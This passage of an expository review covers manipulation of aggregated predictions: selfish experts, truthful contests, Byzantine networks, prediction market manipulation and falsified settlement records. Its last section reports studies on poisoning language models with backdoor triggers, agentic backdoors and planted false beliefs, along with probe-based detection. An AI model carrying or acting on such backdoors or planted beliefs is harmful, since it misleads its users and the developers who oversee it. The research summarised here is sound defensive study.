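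Extra malicious experts do little to weaken this kind of guarantee. With a suitable step size, the regret bound of $2\sqrt{T\log N}$ for $N$ experts over $T$ rounds holds however the malicious experts behave. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound relative to a single honest expert is 167 with one malicious expert and 743 with a million.

### Exaggerating to win a contest

Experts who do not want to harm the learner may still misreport to win a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters competing for a single prize, which goes to whoever has the better score. The first believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if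 it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

Forecasters do behave this way. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to forecast college basketball games said he had modelled what his competitors would submit as well as who would win each game. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that always picks its winner by a fixed rule cannot give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. With a limited number of possible results, small changes in a forecast often make no difference to who wins. They therefore use a lottery. If $s_i$ is forecaster $i$'s score, equal to 1 minus the squared error, then with $n$ forecasters the chance of winning is

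$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s_j\Big)$$

These chances sum to one and are never negative. A forecaster's own report affects only $s_i$, so she has the best chance of winning when she maximises her expected score, which requires an honest report. In the example, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports 0.8 and 49.4% if she reports 0.95.

The lottery barely favours the better forecaster, although under mild conditions no other truthful contest between two people over one event does better. For many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the true probability is always 0.8, a forecaster who says 0.8 needs about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of beating one who says 0.9. If both were honest, giving the prize to the forecaster with the higher total score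 would take only about 170 events. Against a rival who always says 0.5, the forecaster who says 0.8 needs about 330 events under the lotteries. The lotteries guarantee honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) also recommends lotteries, but warns that they may fail if forecasters care more about being known as the best than about the prize. Someone who enters many contests can take large risks in each and publicise only the successes. The platform must also reward good forecasts with enough extra lottery tickets to justify the work.

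Exaggeration does not always make a group less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts beats a simple average of honest ones. More sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually outperform simple averages and can make better use of honest reports.

### When weighting rewards honest reports

A learner that weights experts by their records is also running a contest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, ask what happens when each expert wants as much weight as possible. In their model, a standard learner multiplies an expert's weight by $1-\eta\ell$ after a loss of $\ell$, so experts maximise their expected weight by minimising their expected loss. With squared error, the best report is the expert's true belief. With absolute error, an expert who believes that an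 event has probability $b$ and reports $p$ has an expected loss of

$$b(1-p) + (1-b)p = b + p(1-2b)$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best report is always 0 or 1. An expert who thinks the probability is 0.49 will report 0. If a second expert is certain the event will happen and reports 1, the learner sees two opposite reports of equal weight, although the experts' true beliefs, taken together, clearly favour the event.

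Roughgarden and Schrijvers compare how learners judged by absolute error perform with honest and selfish experts. With honest experts, a learner that must answer yes or no can keep its long-run loss within twice that of the best expert, and a randomising learner can match the best expert. With selfish experts, the standard yes-or-no rule can lose at least four times as much as the best expert would have lost by reporting its true beliefs. Rules they designed to encourage honesty reduce this factor to $2+\sqrt2$ (about 3.4) for yes-or-no learners and 2.62 for randomising learners. Under mild conditions, no rule can make average regret vanish when experts are selfish.

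Bayesian updating has the same weakness. Suppose an expert with 1% of the weight believes a coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads, and all the others say 0.5. If the expert reports honestly, its expected weight after one flip is 1.04%. If it claims to be certain of heads, its expected weight is 1.19%, although it has a 40% chance of losing all its weight. Log loss rewards honesty in an expert who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its weight, because that expert would never risk ending up with zero weight.

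Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. Scoring experts by squared error then no longer guarantees honest reports. Suppose one expert thinks an event has a probability of 0.5 and all the others say it is impossible. If it happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of weight the expert keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The expert can therefore expect a larger share by reporting a probability above 0.5. With $\eta = 0.5$ and equal starting weights, its best report is about 0.53 if there are three experts and about 0.67 if there are many.

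Their remedy compares each expert's loss with the weighted average loss $\bar\ell$ and changes the expert's share $\pi_i$ in proportion to the difference:

$$\pi_i' = \pi_i\,\big(1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\big)$$

The shares still sum to one, so the learner doesn't have to rescale them. An expert's next share falls linearly with its own loss, so with squared error an honest report maximises its expected share. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) notes that any update linear in the loss has this property.

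This rule has the same regret bound as ordinary multiplicative weights. The best expert's share starts at $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of experts, and can never exceed 1. The bound follows from taking logarithms of the product of that share's updates and using $\ln(1-x) \ge -x-x^2$ for $x$ up to one half. Ensuring honesty therefore does not worsen the order of the bound for bounded losses. With squared error, however, ordinary methods can keep regret at order $\ln K$ for any length of contest if the experts are honest, and Freeman and colleagues' rule does not match this.

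Regret is also higher when the learner hears from only one expert per round. Freeman and colleagues' method for that case has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for ordinary methods with honest experts. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proves that no choice of settings for this method can improve that order.

These guarantees assume that experts care only about their weight in the next round. An expert who plans further ahead might accept a loss now for more influence later. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method that makes honesty strictly optimal for such experts while keeping regret low. For each past round, the method picks one expert at random and gives them a penalty point with a probability that rises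 with their loss in that round. It then follows the expert with the fewest points, and it redraws all the penalties every round.

The method's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{TN}$, where $N$ is the number of experts, instead of $\sqrt{T\log N}$. Sybils therefore raise the regret bound much more, because a hundredfold increase in the number of experts multiplies it by ten. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful method can do better, but have not proved it. Like the lotteries on separate events, their method assumes that each expert treats the rounds as independent. No incentive to gain weight restrains an expert whom someone else is paying to mislead the learner.

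### Networks in which some learners lie

Learners in a network may have to rely on one another's reports without ever seeing outcomes that would expose a liar. Su and Vaidya, and Mitra and colleagues, have studied such networks when at most $f$ learners lie. An honest learner can protect itself by trimming its neighbours' reports. For each hypothesis, it discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest probabilities they report and adopts the smallest that remains. It then rescales its beliefs to sum to one.

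Suppose $f = 2$ and a learner has seven neighbours. Three honest neighbours give a false hypothesis probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, two honest but undecided neighbours each give it 0.5, and two liars each give it 0.99. The smallest report left after trimming is 0.03, so the learner rejects the hypothesis. If the liars instead give the true hypothesis a probability of zero, trimming removes both of those reports, and the learner adopts a value no lower than the lowest honest one.

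To reject a false hypothesis this way, the learner needs at least $f+1$ honest neighbours who have already rejected it. Up to $f$ of its informed neighbours may be liars, so it needs $2f+1$ informed neighbours in total. For every pair of hypotheses, any group of learners whose own data cannot separate the two must therefore have at least one member who hears from $2f+1$ learners outside the group. That member learns the truth and can then inform the rest. With only $2f$ outside sources, half could support each hypothesis, and the learner could not tell which half was lying.

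Sybils defeat this protection easily. A learner that allows for ten liars needs 21 informed neighbours, and an attacker who controls eleven of them can stop it from rejecting a false hypothesis. The influence limiter can work even when most accounts are false, provided it allows for that many, because the target's own ratings eventually reveal which accounts were misleading.

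## Prediction markets whose prices or outcomes are manipulated

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and the price serves as a forecast of the event's probability. Influence depends on money, so splitting a fixed sum among a thousand fake accounts moves the price no further than trading it all from one. An attacker can still push the price away from the truth by trading, usually at a loss, or falsify the record that decides which contracts pay, which can be profitable.

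### Wealth as posterior weight

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. This rule, known as Kelly betting, gives the fastest compound growth over a long series of bets.

Suppose a trader with wealth $w$ gives the event a probability of $p$ and buys $q$ contracts at a price of $m$. Her expected log wealth is

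$$p\,\log\big(w+(1-m)q\big) + (1-p)\,\log\big(w-mq\big)$$

This is largest when $q = w(p-m)/\big(m(1-m)\big)$, where a negative number means a bet against the event. Substituting this quantity back gives her wealth afterwards:

$$w' = w\,\frac{p}{m}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad w' = w\,\frac{1-p}{1-m}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

Each contract has a buyer and a seller, so the traders' net quantities sum to zero. This condition gives the price $m = \sum_i w_i p_i$, where $w_i$ is trader $i$'s share of all the money. The price is therefore the mixture forecast, and the formula for wealth is Bayes' theorem with wealth shares as the weights.

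For example, one trader thinks a coin is fair, another thinks heads has a probability of 0.8, and each has $50. The price of a contract on heads is 0.65. The second trader stakes $21.43 on heads and the first stakes $11.54 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the second trader has $61.54 of the $100, and a Bayesian who gave the two hypotheses equal priors would give that trader's hypothesis a probability of 61.5%. If it lands tails, the second trader has $28.57, and the posterior for that trader's hypothesis is 28.6%.

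Beygelzimer and colleagues use the fact that no trader can own more than all the money in the market to bound the market's regret on any sequence of outcomes. The bound is the same one that holds for a Bayesian mixture, and it also limits what a manipulator can do with a single injection of money. If a manipulator arrives with nine times as much money as everyone else combined, every other trader's starting share falls to a tenth of what it was, which raises the bound by only 2.3 nats.

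The derivation assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price and do not learn from the price. Many real bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to moving their belief part of the way toward the price. In a simulated market of 100 traders who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price behaved like a running average in which each result's weight falls by 4% every round. The tracker from the first section also gives old results gradually less weight.

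### When accurate traders grow rich

The market selection hypothesis is economists' term for the idea that markets shift wealth toward accurate forecasters. It is true almost by definition if traders use Kelly betting, but it may not be if they bet in other ways. For example, a trader who correctly gives an event a probability of 0.8 and stakes everything on it each round has an 89% chance of losing everything within ten rounds.

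Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that traders do not need to follow the Kelly rule if they choose sensibly how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that when traders can bet on everything they disagree about, only their patience and beliefs determine who survives.

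Patience matters because money that a trader spends no longer earns influence. If Kelly bettors 1 and 2 keep shares $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ of their wealth in the market each round, and give the outcome probabilities $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$, then

$$\frac{w_1'}{w_2'} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\cdot\frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)}\cdot\frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

When a fair coin is flipped repeatedly, a trader who puts the probability of heads at 0.5 gains an average of 0.223 nats of log wealth per flip on a rival who puts it at 0.8. She loses that advantage if the share of her wealth she keeps in the market after each flip is less than 80% of the share he keeps. Against a rival who puts the probability at 0.55, she falls behind if she spends about 0.5% more of her wealth per flip than he does.

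A manipulator who adds outside money to their account is an extreme case of unequal saving. Suppose everyone else correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, while the manipulator bets as if it were 0.8 and adjusts the account after every flip to hold 10% of the market's wealth. The price stays at 0.53 for as long as the manipulator keeps paying, which costs an average of 0.33% of the market's wealth per flip. The other traders' wealth typically doubles about every 380 flips, and so does the manipulator's cost per flip. To keep the price at 0.65, the manipulator would have to hold half of the market's wealth and lose an average of 4.9% of the market's wealth per flip, so a distortion five times as large costs 15 times as much.

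Selection can also fail in an incomplete market, where traders cannot bet on some of their disagreements. A trader who foresees a drought gains nothing from that forecast if no contract depends on rainfall. And someone who saves more because they overestimate the return on the available assets may grow richer than better forecasters.

### A false model that earns more

If traders' beliefs change how other people act, traders with a false model can earn more than traders with a true one. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study populations whose members hold different models of a game, learn from their results, and multiply according to what they earn. One false model that can invade a population holding the correct model resembles an illusion of control, because its followers think the outcome depends only on their own choices.

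For example, suppose two firms share a market where the price is 12 minus their total output and production is free. If both have correct models, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose a new firm faces one of these firms and believes the price is $A - q/2$, where $q$ is its own output and $A$ is a number it learns from experience. Its rival recognises it and produces $(12-q)/2$, the most profitable response. The true price is then $6 - q/2$, so the newcomer learns that $A = 6$ and its false model fits the data perfectly. The newcomer produces 6 units and earns 18, while its rival produces 3 and earns 9. But while such newcomers are rare, firms with correct models mostly meet one another and average nearly 16, which is less than the newcomer's 18, so the false model spreads.

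The false model is more dangerous when the newcomer can learn within it. If demand rises so that the price is 24 minus total output, the newcomer learns that $A = 12$ and earns 72, compared with 64 for each firm when both have correct models. A firm that kept believing $A = 6$ would earn only 54. He and Libgober prove that in some environments an invader that learns within a false model can do better than the correct model, although no invader with a single fixed belief can.

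The advantage may depend on how common the false model is. If two of these newcomers met while each was producing 6 units, they would drive the price to zero. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), an earlier version of the work, adds that someone who faces a decision alone does at least as well in the long run with a correct model, provided the data can distinguish the hypotheses. It also cites Blume and Easley for the same conclusion about markets in which no trader can affect prices and trade leaves no mutual gains unrealized. This roughly describes a small bettor on tomorrow's weather, but not a candidate who buys contracts on her own victory to impress donors.

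### Can a manipulator make the price more accurate?

A manipulator who buys at too high a price gives money to whoever sells. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that this subsidy can attract better-informed traders. In their model, the manipulator wants the price close to a private target. The other traders know that the manipulator exists and know the target's average but not its actual value. They allow for the average push, so it has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the push hides informed trades, which makes them more profitable.

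The effect on accuracy comes from the number of people who then find it worth paying for information. In a standard model of this type, suppose $n$ traders know an asset's true value. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of everyone else's uncertainty about that value, and $\sigma_u$ that of the random orders. Each informed trader's expected profit, and the variance that remains after others see the price, are

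$$\frac{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v}{(n+1)\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_v^2}{n+1}$$

Suppose $\sigma_v$ is $1, $\sigma_u$ is 1,000 contracts and the information costs $150. Two informed traders would each earn $236 before that cost, but three would each earn only $144, so two people buy the information and the price removes two thirds of the uncertainty. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders raise $\sigma_u$ to 2,000, four informed traders would each earn $200 before the cost, but five would each earn only $149, so four people buy the information and the price removes four fifths of the uncertainty.

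If the number of informed traders were fixed, the noise would not change the accuracy. The argument therefore depends on people who can obtain better information, have enough money to trade on it, and expect manipulation without misjudging its usual direction. It also depends on an honest record of the outcome, since informed traders must eventually collect their winnings.

Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether manipulators can make market prices less accurate. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, gave participants partial information about an asset's value and paid some of them to distort the price. The manipulators did not make the price less accurate, because the other participants changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating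 Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to distort the price could make it useless as a forecast.

### Random bets in 817 live markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that laboratory markets usually involve a few groups of students trading on abstract facts, such as the number of balls in an urn. They ran their own experiment on Manifold, a site where users create markets on almost any question. At the time, users could not turn the site's currency back into cash, but they could donate their winnings to charity.

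Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough "yes" contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, bought enough "no" contracts to lower it by 5 in the second, and did nothing in the third. Their bets created a 10-point gap between the first two groups. Random assignment matters because a historical episode doesn't show what the price would have been without the manipulation.

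The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had reversed a quarter of the change after a week but less than half after two months. In an older experiment, Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled large bets on racehorses. Rasooly and Rozzi note that the effects seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. However, horse races settle quickly, and regular bettors may broadly agree on the right odds.

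Some markets corrected themselves faster than others. The table gives the share of the change that other traders had reversed after a week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
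| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

A fifth comparison, by number of comments, gave a result in the same direction. None of the five results would be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted all of them from a model of how traders react.

In that model, traders are risk-averse, have limited money and hold different beliefs. A simulated market with 11 such traders reversed only about 40% of a five-point push, even when nobody learned from the price. If traders took the price as their own belief, they reversed none of it. An independent forecast, such as one from Metaculus, should help because it gives traders another source to learn from.

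The small reward for correcting a price may also explain the slow recovery. Manifold's prices come from an automated dealer that holds $y$ "yes" contracts and $n$ "no" contracts, quotes a price of $n/(n+y)$ for "yes", and in the simplest case keeps the product of the two holdings constant. If the dealer starts with 1,000 of each, raising the price from 50% to 55% takes a stake of about 106 units of Manifold's currency. If the true probability is 50%, the manipulator expects to lose about 5 units, and a trader who pushes the price back expects to gain the same amount. At Manifold's exchange rate, that gain was worth a five-cent donation to charity. The experimenters also excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, so traders had little to gain from correcting prices in the markets they tested.

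Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars, with shocks of 4 points and an average stake of $15.72. The gap shrank over six days but remained positive on every day, so real money did not remove the effect. They expect that a push of a given size might last longer in a very large market, because reversing it would cost more and traders might take the expensive bet behind it as a sign of inside information.

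These results contradict the claim that traders quickly undo any manipulation, but they do not refute Hanson and Oprea. Each bet was a one-off that traders did not expect, while the subsidy argument concerns manipulation that traders expect and prepare for. A lasting price shift also need not reduce accuracy much. In a calibrated market, an error of 3.75 points, half the gap that remained after a week, adds only 0.0014 to the average squared error. But an error of that size may be enough for a manipulator who needs to move a price from 48% to 52% before a newspaper quotes it.

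A distorted price might even help bring about the outcome it predicts. In NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026), the economist Rajiv Sethi says that election markets "have the possibility of being a self-fulfilling prophecy". If a manipulator lowers a candidate's price and the candidate's backers give up as a result, the manipulator may get the election result they wanted and also win the bet.

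### Falsifying the record that settles the bet

A trader who knows that the official record will be false can profit by betting on what it will show. If an event is priced at 2%, a trader who is certain that the record will show it stakes everything and ends up with 50 times as much money. The market transfers wealth to this trader from people who correctly predicted what really happened, just as Bayesian updating would shift weight to a predictor that anticipated the false record.

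When an attacker can falsify the result, honest traders subsidize the attacker, the reverse of the subsidy Hanson and Oprea describe. A larger market also becomes a more tempting target. Suppose an automated dealer like Manifold's holds 950 "yes" and 50 "no" contracts, so the price of "yes" is 5%. An attacker who spends 50 on "yes" and then falsifies the result makes a profit of 475. If the dealer held ten times as many contracts, moving the price by a given amount would cost ten times as much, but an attacker who spent 500 and falsified the result would make a profit of 4,750.

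This kind of error appeared in November 2025 on Polymarket, a large prediction market that takes bets in cryptocurrency. One contract was on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. According to a copy of the rules published by Struct, the contract would pay if a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, showed any part of a particular intersection in red by the deadline. A later loss of control would not change the result.

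ISW (2025) confirmed that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map on the night of 15 to 16 November, and that staff removed it before the next day's work began. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* linked the edit, which showed a false Russian advance, to the contract's payout. It placed the edit on the morning of the 15th, Washington time, which does not fit ISW's account. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to profit by as much as 33,000%, which implies they had paid about 0.3 cents per dollar of winnings. ISW's statement did not mention betting or give a motive for the edit. ISW later told 404 Media that it strenuously objected to its maps being used to settle bets.

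A second case involved a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport that Polymarket used to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reported that on 15 April 2026 the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, after an afternoon peak of 18.8°C. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. The contracts for those two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, each with more than double the usual volume.

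*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that Polymarket users won $14,000 and $20,000 on the two readings. France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. At the time of these reports, nobody had confirmed what caused the jumps in the readings or whether the winning traders were responsible.

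Both contracts paid on the most extreme value in a record. A brief patch of red on the map was enough to settle the Myrnohrad contract, and a single reading can set a day's highest temperature, so the breakdown point is practically zero. Using the median of the highest temperatures at five weather stations would force an attacker to falsify readings at three of them. Polymarket instead moved its Paris contracts to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, so they still depend on a single instrument. Delaying settlement would also help. ISW removed the false advance within hours, so a contract that waited for the next day's reviewed map would not have paid on it. ISW has since begun to mark its map as final once the day's changes are complete.

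Independent observers quickly noticed the sensor readings: members of a French weather association reported both jumps, and a meteorologist whose company uses the station for insurance contracts saw that the humidity had plunged at the same moment. Such checks work for weather because many related measurements exist, but they are harder on a front line, where reliable reports are scarce.

If traders expect tampering, the price reflects the chance of tampering as well as the chance of the event, even on days when nobody tampers. Suppose a certain temperature has a 5% chance of occurring, and traders think there is a 10% chance that someone will fake the reading if it does not occur. The correct price for a contract that pays if that temperature is recorded is 14.5%. This is a good forecast of what will be recorded, but anyone who reads it as a weather forecast will think the temperature is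 nearly three times as likely as it is.

Platforms also try to catch the people responsible. Polymarket's head of investigations told NPR that her team of 16 receives hundreds of alerts a day and had investigated dozens of bets on the 2026 midterm elections for insider trading or manipulation. Polymarket's international platform still allows anonymous trading. Kalshi, its main rival, said it had blocked dozens of campaign staff from betting on elections, but one campaign staff member told NPR about getting around the block.

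Even a market that no efficient trader can beat depends on accurate records to settle its bets. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) construct a computable procedure that prices mathematical statements, where each price is the probability assigned to the statement being true. A separate process gradually announces theorems. The procedure simulates a growing list of trading strategies, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which their combined trades make essentially no profit. They prove that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited gains from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This guarantee covers every efficient manipulator, but only in the long run, with no useful deadline. It measures gains and losses in the possible worlds that agree with the theorems announced so far, and the proof assumes that the process announces only real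 theorems. If the process announced a falsehood and never contradicted it, the price of that falsehood would approach 1. A contradiction would leave no consistent world in which to measure a trader's gains, so the guarantee would hold for any prices.

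## Language models and voting ensembles trained on poisoned data

A large language model is also a predictor that learns from data outsiders can falsify. It assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its developers train it by adjusting its parameters to reduce its log loss on a huge collection of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish falsehoods without staking money on them.

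### About 250 documents

Earlier studies of such attacks assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so large models would be very hard to attack if attackers needed a fixed share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount.

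Researchers trained language models on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each combination of settings.

The researchers measured the attack's success by how much perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, increased after the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

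The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset to shape a model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

A much simpler learner that predicts coin flips behaves the same way. Suppose it keeps a separate estimate of the chance of heads for flips that follow a signal, starting from a uniform prior. After 250 heads in a row following the signal, it gives heads a probability of 251/252, or 99.6%, no matter how many flips without the signal it has seen. Similarly, clean text provides little direct evidence about what should follow a rare trigger, because the trigger seldom appears there. But a neural network does not fully separate its estimates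 in this way. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related attack, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German.

### Where the constant number fails

The experiment planted a response to a trigger in the models, but no false beliefs about the world. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the response would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether planting more complex behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

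In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined both questions. They tried to get a model that operates a computer to run a harmful command when a trigger was present. Their models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the attacker could poison only the first stage of training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in the finished models, although each of the five set-ups was run only once. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of test prompts.

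The attack became much stronger when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger and 32 attempts per prompt, it succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. All three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean text, so the larger model learned more from the same documents. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests did not reveal the attack. These results suggest that 250 documents are enough for some simple behaviours, but an attacker may need far more for others.

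An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to poison a larger share of its data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that perplexity on clean text rose approximately as a power of the poisoned share. It also proves that if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share, the damage normally grows with the square of that share, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The trained models did not follow this rule exactly, since the power was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

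### Planted beliefs

A planted falsehood usually competes with accurate documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier evidence that when claims conflict, models adopt the more frequent one or the one whose source looks more trustworthy. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore probably depends on how much accurate text discusses the same claim.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false continuation of the same prompt, measured by comparing their likelihoods. A model that merely repeats a sentence could pass this test. Slocum and colleagues set harder tests. They used a language model to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that treated a falsehood as true. They then further trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They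 did this for each of 24 falsehoods, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

One falsehood was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it would apply the falsehood without a direct question about it. They also challenged the planted beliefs in several ways:

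- They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles.
- They showed it a text containing the falsehood and asked it to find the error.
- They had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns of conversation.

Most of the planted beliefs survived, but those that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a second model, Qwen3-32B. In one case, its reasoning included 350°F and identified it as the common advice, but it still answered 450°F.

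Stating a falsehood in the prompt had a weaker effect. The model would use the claim but often abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried an intermediate method, training a model on documents that matched whatever false facts its prompt contained. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still abandoned the beliefs when someone pushed back over several turns. Training on 10,000 documents about a single falsehood produced stronger beliefs.

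Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models internally represented the planted falsehoods as false. They used probes, which are simple classifiers designed to separate true from false statements using a model's internal activity. Standard probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as true. Probes trained to find planted falsehoods detected most of them in a smaller model, but missed the most plausible ones, which a human reader would also have the most trouble spotting. A developer could therefore use probes as a partial check.

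In these experiments, the model received additional training after its main training, and half of the additional text stated the falsehood. An outsider who can only publish web pages cannot control the proportion of false text or when the model is trained on it. The results therefore show how firmly a model can hold a planted falsehood, but not how easily an outsider could plant one.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the outsider's. They planted statements favouring one company over a competitor in the main training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When they made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model preferred the favoured company's name in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow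 requests, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

The smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift and the largest only about 14%. In the study by Hu and colleagues, however, larger models were more vulnerable. The two studies differed in the planted behaviour, the later training and the measure of success, so they do not establish how vulnerability changes with size.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted web text would reach a training set. They simulated the process without posting anything on live sites and found that about one attempt in 750 would get through text extraction and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would need nearly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the data.

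### Propaganda in the training data

The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data rather than to reach human readers. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) reports that the network's material has also entered several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it for training.

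Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported an audit by the watchdog NewsGuard in which chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses. Despite the headline, NewsGuard described the network as infiltrating retrieved data, the pages a chatbot looks up while answering. The audit does not show that any model learned the claims in training. The remedies differ because an operator can block a retrieved site at once but cannot easily remove what a model has learned.

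Pages from the Pravda network have begun to appear in collections that developers use for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group DFRLab, examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. The archive held only 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 but about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab also tested whether a large Meta model could complete known propaganda articles from their first sentences. That model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether models had learned from them.

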